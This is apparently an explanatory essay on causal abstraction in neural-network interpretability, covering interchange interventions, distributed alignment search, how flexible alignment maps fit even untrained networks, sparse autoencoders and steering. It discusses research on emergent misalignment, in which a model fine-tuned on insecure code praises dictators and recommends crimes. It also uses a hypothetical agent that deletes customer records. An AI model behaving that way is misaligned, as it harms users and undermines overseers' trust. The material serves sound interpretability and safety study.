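error = max over i and u of distance(τ(L(u, i)), H(σ(u), ω(i)))

They use whichever translation of contexts, σ, makes this maximum smallest. An error of 0 means that the simpler model is a τ-abstraction. The investigator chooses the distance and can give some variables more weight than others, so two investigators who agree on all the facts may grade the same model differently.

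When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over contexts for each intervention and then take the largest average. The result can be much smaller than the worst-case error. Suppose the analyst thinks that k stands for E, only interventions on k are allowed, and the distance is 1 if the prediction of D is wrong and 0 if it is right. The worst-case error is 1. If the eight combinations are equally likely, the prediction is wrong in one of them when k is set to 0 and in three when k is set to 1. The average errors are therefore 1/8 and 3/8, and the larger is 3/8.

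Suppose that the only allowed intervention is setting k to 0, and that the combination M = 1, P = 1 and C = 0 occurs on one night in 1,000. The average error is only 0.001, but the one night on which the model is wrong is the night of the deletion. An average error can be suitable for forecasting how often records will disappear and still badly mislead someone trying to explain a particular disappearance.

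There are also good reasons to average. Beckers and colleagues think a simpler model is often meant to exclude far-fetched cases, so they define another measure that weights the detailed ways of carrying out each intervention by how likely they are, as an intervention kernel does. For people who can tolerate small errors, they suggest measuring the probability of an error above a chosen size.

### Swapping parts of a network's state

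A neural network is a causal model. Its variables include its *activations*, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input, and its weights determine the equations that relate these variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set the variables exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy. An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), adapted Beckers and Halpern's definitions to networks.

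Researchers don't know which activations stand for a variable of the simpler model, or which values to set them to. An *interchange intervention* takes the values from the network itself. Researchers run the network on a *source* input and record some of its activations. Then they run it on a *base* input, replace the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network run. They also run the simpler model on the base input, with the variable set to the value it had on the source input. If the alignment map is right, the network's output agrees with the simpler model's.

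*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these swaps after which the simpler model and the network give the same output. When the base and the source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy, the proportion of inputs for which the two outputs match.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For each pair, the simpler model has a variable for whether the shapes match. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If we replace the base's value for the first pair with the source's, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer should change to "true".

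With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it gave the predicted answer every time. A network that learns the task from examples is harder to test because we can't tell from its weights where the two variables are.

### Learning where a variable sits

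The obvious approach is to look for a separate group of units for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong in a network with only two hidden units. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

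h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h₁ with the source's. In the simpler model, both inputs are now 1, so the output should be "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, which adds up to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The network matches the simpler model on the other 15 combinations of base and source, for an accuracy of about 94%.

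The simpler model is right, but the alignment map is wrong because the two hidden units hold the inputs in a coordinate system that is tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, one coordinate equals x₁, the other equals x₂, and all 16 swaps agree.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher proposes a simpler model, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For many pairs of base and source, the algorithm rotates the activations, replaces the base's coordinates for one or more variables with the source's, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the simpler model's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Any leftover coordinates are for activity that should not affect the behaviour, according to *Addressing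 divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

Researchers can then score the finished rotation on swaps that the search did not use, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. In the original method, they have to try several numbers of coordinates to find the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number along with the rotation.

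Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the task with pairs of shapes, and DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy. DAS also reached 100% on a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### What a high score supports

A perfect score on every possible swap means that the network and the simpler model respond identically to all interventions of this kind. Researchers can then change the network's answer predictably by changing the variable at the location the search found. This is stronger evidence than a *probe* provides. A probe is a small model trained to read a concept off the activations, and it can succeed even if the network never uses the information it reads. A probe for exposed records would work perfectly on unit k.

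Scores below 100% are harder to interpret, because accuracy is an average. The network with two hidden units scored 94% with the wrong alignment map. The score also depends on which inputs the researchers sample. If a failure is rare, the swaps relevant to it will hardly affect the score.

Swaps can only test activations that some input produces. Researchers can also *steer* a network, for example by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that steering may target activations that are the same for every input. Swapping these activations would never change the output, but steering them might change it a great deal. A successful interchange analysis gives researchers some control over the network, but control by steering doesn't tell them how the network normally reaches its answers.

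Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a variable has the right name. In the task with sentences, the two sentences differed by one word, and the simpler model had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". The score was 100%, but Geiger and colleagues found that the entailment variable could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. They describe it as a "data structure" that holds the two words, not as a representation of the relation between them. In the task with shapes, the score was also 100%, but the variables did not split this way, and the network stored what the simpler model's variables stood for.

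DAS also depends on an expert to define the variables, since it only learns where they are located in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of method "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the network for it. To test whether "self-preservation" caused an agent's failure, somebody would have to write equations for what the agent does at each level of self-preservation. This is easy for matching shapes, but two experts could well write different equations for self-preservation, and they would then be testing different hypotheses under the same name. The search also can't find causes outside the network, such as an administrator's decision to grant wide permissions, though the network may hold information about that decision.

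A high score also doesn't rule out other simpler models. DAS considers only rotations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues want to allow more flexible maps as well, because networks may not store every concept in a form that a rotation can isolate. But more flexible maps make high scores easier to get, and a search with no restrictions on its map can make almost any simpler model fit.

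## How many causal models fit the same network

Distributed alignment search tests one simplified causal model of a network at a time, so another model with different variables might score just as well. This problem predates neural networks and arises even when people can intervene on a system in any way they like.

### One system, two sets of variables

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), describes two particles that sit on a line and don't affect each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be their positions. We can describe the same particles with two other variables:

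y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Unlike total cholesterol, this redescription discards no information, because anyone who knows y₁ and y₂ can calculate x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3.

| | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set y₁ to 10 and leave y₂ alone | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Moving the first particle changes one x variable but both y variables, while changing y₁ alone requires moving both particles. A researcher who uses the x variables will therefore see moving one particle as a clean intervention and changing y₁ as two interventions. A researcher who uses the y variables will think the opposite, though they will agree about where both particles end up in either case.

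*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear causal models in general. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) uses Eberhardt's two-variable example to show that even with interventions available, it may remain unsettled which variables to use.

The positions may still seem more natural variables because the particles are in different places. Changing y₁ alone would require coordinated moves in two places at the same instant, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Spirtes grants that this might make the positions the right variables here, but doubts that the argument helps in most sciences. A country's GDP and inflation, for example, are not in separate places. A drug could also change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. In a neural network, the units are separate, but researchers can set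 a mixture of units as easily as a single one.

Simplicity is another reason to prefer the positions. If the positions are independent and vary equally, y₁ and y₂ have a correlation of 0.8, even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Spirtes redescribes a system in which A causes B and gets two variables that each influence the other. More generally, Eberhardt says in *Causal Macro Variables* that arbitrary choices of variables lead to correlated errors, which are correlations among the influences that the model leaves unexplained. A researcher can prefer variables that avoid these complications, but no experiment on the particles could test that preference, because the competing descriptions make the same predictions. *The problem of variable choice* (Woodward 2016) also assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends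 several criteria for choosing them.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) redescribes a small circuit in the same way. The circuit does a version of the task with two pairs of shapes. One description has a variable for each pair, which records whether that pair matches. The other keeps the variable for the first pair but replaces the second variable with "agreement", which is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. In that description, the circuit computes agreement directly from the inputs and copies it to the output.

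| | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Agreement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| Set the first to 0, hold the second pair fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | False |
| Set the first to 0, hold agreement fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | True |

The variable for the first pair is a cause of the answer in one description but not in the other, although it has the same value in both whenever the circuit runs normally. Two analysts who report these results would accept each other's rows of the table, because they carried out different interventions under the same name.

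### When a failed prediction counts

If a model's predictions fail, its defenders can always say that nobody carried out the right intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A's distribution. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 without affecting A, she says her prediction was right.

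Sofia's test is circular because she counts an action as an intervention on B only if A does what her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading, every causal model that fits the observed data also predicts the effects of every intervention correctly, and no action could show it to be false. They also prove that every non-circular reading of "intervention" violates at least one of four intuitive requirements, and they examine five such readings.

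Suppose a reviewer says that a clearer instruction would have stopped an agent from deleting customer records. The company rewrites the instruction, and the agent deletes the records again. If the reviewer can always reply that the new wording must have changed something besides clarity, no rewrite could prove them wrong. The reviewer therefore needs to say beforehand which rewrites count as changing only the instruction's clarity.

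Researchers who study networks face this problem too, even though they can set activations exactly. The alignment map determines which change to the activations counts as an intervention on "self-preservation" or "the first pair matches", and a search algorithm adjusts the map until the outputs match the simpler model's.

### Fitting any algorithm to a network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how much freedom this gives. Suppose that the alignment map may be any invertible function of each layer's activations, however complicated. Then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, in the sense that every interchange intervention produces the output that the algorithm predicts. (An algorithm here is a simpler causal model.) The theorem has five assumptions:

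1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
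5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third fail in some settings. They prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture for language models, if the weights are still random and the numbers are not rounded.

An invented network shows why the theorem holds. Suppose we number the 81 inputs of the shape task. The network stores the input's number, n, in one unit, leaves a second unit at 0, and looks up the answer for the number in the first unit. It doesn't store whether either pair matches.

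An alignment map can nevertheless turn each ordinary state (n, 0) into two coordinates, one for whether the first pair matches and one for n. Flipping the first coordinate gives a combination that no input produces, so whoever designs the map can choose which activations that combination stands for. They choose (m, n), where m is the number of some input with the answer the simpler model predicts. The network looks up m and gives that answer, so every swap succeeds and the score is 100%.

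This trick depends on the theorem's assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations, there must be a suitable m for each answer, and a spare unit must keep the altered states distinct. The proof constructs such a map layer by layer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce an answer when given the right activations. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

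Researchers face a choice that Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A linear map, such as the rotation in distributed alignment search, can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. For example, some studies have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But if researchers allow arbitrary maps, the test no longer rules out any causal model. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be.

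In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit one network, and that a single algorithm can fit several parts of the same network. So two researchers could find different variables with equal scores, or the same variable in different places. If one of them edited what they took to be the only location of self-preservation in an agent's language model, the other could point to another location that had passed the same test.

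### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem shows that an alignment map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and the researchers searched for the best group of units for each variable. The linear maps are the kind that distributed alignment search uses. The non-linear maps are small reversible neural networks, which the researchers made more powerful by adding layers and units.

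The first experiment used the same two-pair task, but with lists of numbers in place of shapes, and a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially by the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to the maximum in every layer. The choice of map can therefore change where a researcher concludes that the network stores "the first pair matches".

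More worryingly, on the same task the most complex map achieved an accuracy of over 80% for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. But the maps didn't fit every algorithm. One that copied the first of the four lists into a variable and then computed the answer in a single step scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the network held the necessary information but that the non-linear map was not powerful enough to use it.

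The second task was closer to ordinary language. The language model has to complete a sentence that names two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first or the second name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

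The non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. It aligned the algorithm less accurately with the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these small models may store information in a way that is harder for the map to use. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

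For the 410-million-parameter model, they also compared copies from different stages of training. The model began to do the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. The linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely than the other maps' accuracy did.

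A high score with a powerful map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. If an untrained copy of an agent's language model scores as well for "self-preservation" as the trained one, the score is not evidence of what the model learned. The theorem has no limit on network size, but the experiments used networks far smaller than those behind current agents and don't show how easy it would be to learn a misleading map for a large one.

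### Pathways the network does not use

Linear maps can mislead as well. Take the circuit with a decoy, in which h determines whether the records are exposed and k only writes a warning. Now add a unit q that is 0 on every input but would affect the agent if it had any other value. The agent deletes the records if

M + h + 2q > 1.5

Swapping k between two inputs doesn't affect the deletion, and swapping q changes nothing, because q is always 0. But a rotation can mix k and q into two new coordinates, (k + q)/√2 and (k − q)/√2. On the night of the deletion, M, h and k are 1, so both coordinates are about 0.71. On a safe night, when the records are not exposed, both are 0. If we replace the first coordinate with its value from the safe night and rotate back, we get k = 0.5 and q = −0.5. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the agent doesn't delete the records, as the simpler model predicts.

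Every other swap of this coordinate also gives the predicted result, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But neither k nor q contributes to a deletion when the circuit runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen with the kind of intervention distributed alignment search uses. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the finding, changing a mixture of activations can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature researchers want to study. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the interventions and need not be a fundamental flaw. They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

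The researchers may disagree partly because they want to answer different questions. In the example with q, changing the mixed coordinate would have saved the records, so an engineer who only wants to control the agent could use it. But the records did not disappear because of k or q, so the coordinate does not help explain the deletion.

Intervening on a specific stored state can sometimes distinguish a pathway the network uses from one it doesn't. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) built transformers from known programs and compared versions that behaved identically. Later steps read a certain stored state in one version and a duplicate of it in the other. Replacing the original state produced the predicted result in all 64 cases in the first version and in none of the 64 in the second.

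### Which alignment maps to allow

Philosophers faced a similar problem before large neural networks existed. According to an early proposal, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the transitions between them. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have suitable parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this requirement more precise but leaves open which mappings to allow.

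Geiger and colleagues connect this problem to the question of what a network represents. We often judge what an internal state represents by what causes it and what it affects. But an algorithm helps researchers decide which internal states to treat as variables, so they can't settle what the network represents separately from which algorithm it implements. If they allow looser mappings between algorithms and networks, they may have to accept too many claims about what a network represents. For example, they would have to say that the network with numbered inputs represents whether the first pair matches, although it only stores a number and looks up an answer.

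Limiting the maps to linear ones rules out many of these claims. Sutter and colleagues say their results might lead someone to think that networks store information linearly, because the linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance, but they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they expect that researchers will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

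Researchers who use probes to read concepts from activations face the same problem, since a powerful probe can memorise what it is supposed to detect. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues think these methods never fully solved the problem for probes, though other researchers have already applied the memorisation check to causal abstraction.

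Testing a map on new kinds of input is more promising. In the main experiments, the maps worked on test inputs that the search had not used. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the task with Juana and Kristi on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently relied on particular names, and a real variable for their order should not depend on which names are used. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of analysis, and Geiger and colleagues also connect the choice of mappings to generalisation and prediction.

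Weichwald and Peters recommend a similar test for choosing variables in brain research. A model of what causes slow reactions, for instance, should still hold for new people and on new days, as long as these changes don't act directly on reaction time. If it fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong variables or missed an important cause. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is causal, because some models that include non-causes also pass.

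Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, much larger than the Pythia models. One prompt contained a table of people and asked for Alice's job. Another contained a different table and asked for Bob's city. When the researchers copied an internal state from the first run into the second, two of the models answered with Alice's city from the second table every time, and the third did so 83% of the time. The copied state therefore seems to represent which record to read, because copying a stored answer would have produced a job.

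They then fitted a map using only questions about cities and tables with no repeated names. When two records had the same name, the map still selected the right one 91% of the time in one model and 96% in another, compared with about 50% for a method that used only the name. The same stored reference also let the models look up jobs and ages. A map that only stored names or answers could not have produced these results. But Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found the only correct set of variables, and they allow that researchers could break the same operation down in other ways.

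## Hand-picked and learned concepts inside models

Researchers need equations for the whole task to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, but someone explaining an agent's failure often starts with only a word, such as "deception". They can turn the word into a variable by collecting examples of what it describes, or they can have an algorithm extract variables from the network and name them afterwards. These approaches often produce different lists of possible causes for the same behaviour.

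### Concepts from labelled examples

Suppose an engineer suspects that the storage agent's language model has an internal state for "about to delete something". She collects prompts after which the model deletes a file and prompts after which it doesn't, and records the activations for each. The simplest way to get a variable from these recordings is to subtract one average from the other:

w = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

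The result is a *contrast direction*. To detect the concept in new activations h, she multiplies h and w unit by unit and adds up the products. To steer the model towards the concept, she adds a multiple of w to h. For example, with two units and averages of (5, 3) and (1, 1), w = (4, 2). Activations of (4, 2) then score 16 + 4 = 20, while activations of (1, 1) score 4 + 2 = 6.

A linear probe also gives a direction, but an algorithm finds it by adjusting w until the scores separate the two sets of examples as well as possible. Both methods depend heavily on the examples. Suppose the second unit tracks the age of the files, and most of the engineer's deletion examples involve old files. With balanced examples, she might have found w = (4, 0). Steering with her actual w changes both the model's choice and its information about file age, so she can't tell which one affected the outcome.

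Researchers can't collect examples of a concept that nobody has thought of. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that labelling biases researchers towards simple concepts they know how to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use. A cause missing from the researchers' list of concepts can't appear in the explanation.

*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of concepts to explain the decisions of neural networks that manage internet traffic, including one that chooses the picture quality of a video stream. A language model drafts the list from survey papers, and a human operator can edit it. The list for video streaming has 16 concepts. In one case, the network chose low quality although the viewer's buffer was recovering, and Agua attributed the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation".

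Agua's explanations reproduced the networks' decisions with 93–99% fidelity. Patel and colleagues warn that too few concepts lower fidelity and that overlapping concepts make explanations hard to understand. The list of concepts can be incomplete even when fidelity is high. If a missing cause nearly always occurs with a listed one, the explanation can predict the decisions well but include the wrong cause.

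### Concepts without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need examples of any particular concept. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on from a network's activations on a large amount of text, and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction is a *feature*, and the number aᵢ is its strength. Training reduces the error in this sum while penalising the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given text. A person or another language model then names a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study OpenAI's GPT-4o.

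The penalty can merge separate concepts into one feature. Suppose wide permissions and missing confirmation always appear together in the training text, and the network stores them in two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, two separate features at strength 1 give a penalty of 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions can represent both at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4. Training therefore favors the single feature, and an investigator can't use it to tell which of the two settings mattered.

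Autoencoders can also split concepts, in ways that depend on how many features they have. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's description of the activations, showing that it had been missing information. Others could replace features it already had. Leask then trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders and found that features from a large one often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Goyal and colleagues give the example of "Einstein", which an autoencoder could break down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

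Leask concludes that these autoencoders do not find a unique and complete list of basic features, and suggests choosing their size to suit the task. An investigator who picks a size therefore also picks the variables. If "deception" is spread over a dozen features, switching them off one at a time may change little, just as revoking one of two overlapping permissions would not have saved the records.

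### Two benchmarks

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared labelled and learned concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For each task, they sampled 500 concepts from the names already attached to an autoencoder's features. They gave the labelled methods 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

One test was to detect the concept in new text, including text that used a related word in a different sense. The other was to steer the model towards the concept while it followed ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

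Methods such as contrast directions were best at detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on new data. The autoencoder's features were not competitive on either test, even though the tested concepts came from the names of those features.

Some of those feature names may have been bad. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised method. Steering with these features worked almost as well as a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The features were more useful than *AxBench* had suggested, but finding the right ones required supervision that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

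*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested whether each method could find a variable from an expert's causal model. One such variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. If researchers replace the model's value for the position in one question with its value from another, the model should choose the option at the new position. Another variable is the 1 carried when adding two numbers. The sum 17 + 25 carries a 1 and 30 + 47 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

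Distributed alignment search builds directions to match the expert's variable. For the other methods, an algorithm selected the individual units or autoencoder features that best matched that variable. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | Carried 1, Gemma 2 | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 |
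|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the supervised search works best overall and that autoencoder features are no better than the network's own units. The test scores features by how well they match the expert's variables, so a feature gets no credit for revealing a cause that the expert missed. The low scores for the carried 1 may mean that these models don't add the way the expert's causal model does, in which case no method could find the variable.

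The benchmark also leaves out every question the model answers incorrectly, so it measures how well these methods explain successes. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a powerful non-linear map can also score well on an untrained network, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

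### Why detecting a concept is not enough

A direction can detect a concept reliably and still have little influence on what the model does. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why. They measure how much an intervention raises the total probability of the words that express a concept, and show that for a small intervention

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

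Capacity is how much moving along the direction changes the model's output in any way. Responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability the concept's words already have. It is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but about 0.1 when p is 0.01. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the output and the concept's words, so it can be negative.

Shafran and Geva tested contrast directions for 50 concepts in four language models. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could make the model less likely to express it.

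In one example, Shafran and Geva told a model that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the color of box A. They steered the model towards "green" at different words of the prompt. The last word had more than three times the capacity of earlier words, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect of steering was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last word.

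Restricting probes to directions with high capacity improved their median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes apparently relied partly on information that hardly affects the model's output.

A general cause of a behavior may not be an actual cause of a particular failure. A "deception" direction might make a model lie in most test conversations but have no effect, or the opposite effect, in the conversation where an agent failed. To show that the direction caused that failure, researchers would have to intervene on it in that same context.

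### Variables for one behaviour

Goyal and colleagues start from a model's behaviour and look for a few variables that explain it, which suits someone investigating a failure, who doesn't need a list of everything the network represents. Their algorithm sorts the model's responses into classes and learns variables that predict the class from the activations. It assumes that for each variable there are two classes such that changing that variable alone can switch a response from one to the other. Without a restriction like this, many sets of variables would fit equally well, as with the two descriptions of the particles. Goyal and colleagues prove that under this assumption, and another about how the variables determine the classes, the algorithm can recover the true variables, apart from their order and scale.

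They tested this on short biographies and a simulated answer to whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The answer was usually yes for high-paying occupations and no for low-paying ones, and in between it depended on gender. Because the answers were simulated, the researchers knew the two true causes, occupation and gender. In the language model Llama 3.1, the learned variables scored 0.86 for disentanglement, where 1 means that no variable mixes the two causes. The two autoencoder features that best predicted the answer scored at most 0.49. Even when the researchers used the true causes to pick the features, the best score was 0.76.

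The comparison favours their algorithm, because they designed the simulated answers to satisfy its assumption and the autoencoders were not trained on this behaviour. In real refusals by Llama 3.1, they found two variables that they interpreted as harmfulness and topic, but they had no known correct answer to check this against. The assumption can also fail, as it would for the two overlapping grants of access.

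In another approach, the model itself proposes the concepts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) show a language model small batches of texts and ask what distinguishes the ones it puts in different classes. The model then rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, for example by removing sensitivity to light from a patient's description of a headache. The researchers keep a rewrite if it changes at most one or two other concepts, and an algorithm infers from the results which concepts influence each other and the final answer.

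They tried this with three language models. All three proposed similar concepts for diagnosing diseases, and these matched the symptoms other researchers had used to generate the patient descriptions, but the inferred causal graphs still differed. For judging film reviews and comparing answers to questions, both the concepts and the graphs differed.

The concepts that the graph identified as direct causes predicted the models' answers somewhat better than other sets of concepts did on average. For Gemini 2 Flash on diagnosis, for example, accuracy was 67% compared with 61%. But a symptom can predict a diagnosis even if the model didn't rely on it. The same model also proposes the concepts, rewrites the texts and checks the rewrites, so its mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that different batches of texts might have produced different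 concepts.

### One failure in two vocabularies

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to unrelated questions. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone does not fully explain the misalignment.

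Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of misalignment in fine-tuned models among learned features. They compared each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features that had increased most. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment without making the model incoherent. Subtracting these features made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

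The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm, which an expert listing possible causes in advance might easily have left out.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead used a contrast direction, which Wang and colleagues describe as a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned answers minus its average activations on aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

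These explanations sound like rivals, but the arithmetic connects them. If activations are sums of features, then the difference between two averages is

w = Δa₁d₁ + Δa₂d₂ + Δa₃d₃ + …

where Δaᵢ is the difference in the average strength of feature i. Suppose the toxic persona is stronger by 3 in misaligned answers, a sarcasm feature is stronger by 1, and nothing else differs. Then the contrast direction is 3 × toxic persona + 1 × sarcasm. One researcher reports the sum, and another reports its largest part.

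This makes the contrast direction a coarse variable. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could produce them. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. Both coarse and finer variables can explain why a model became misaligned at all, but explaining why it gave false answers requires the finer ones.

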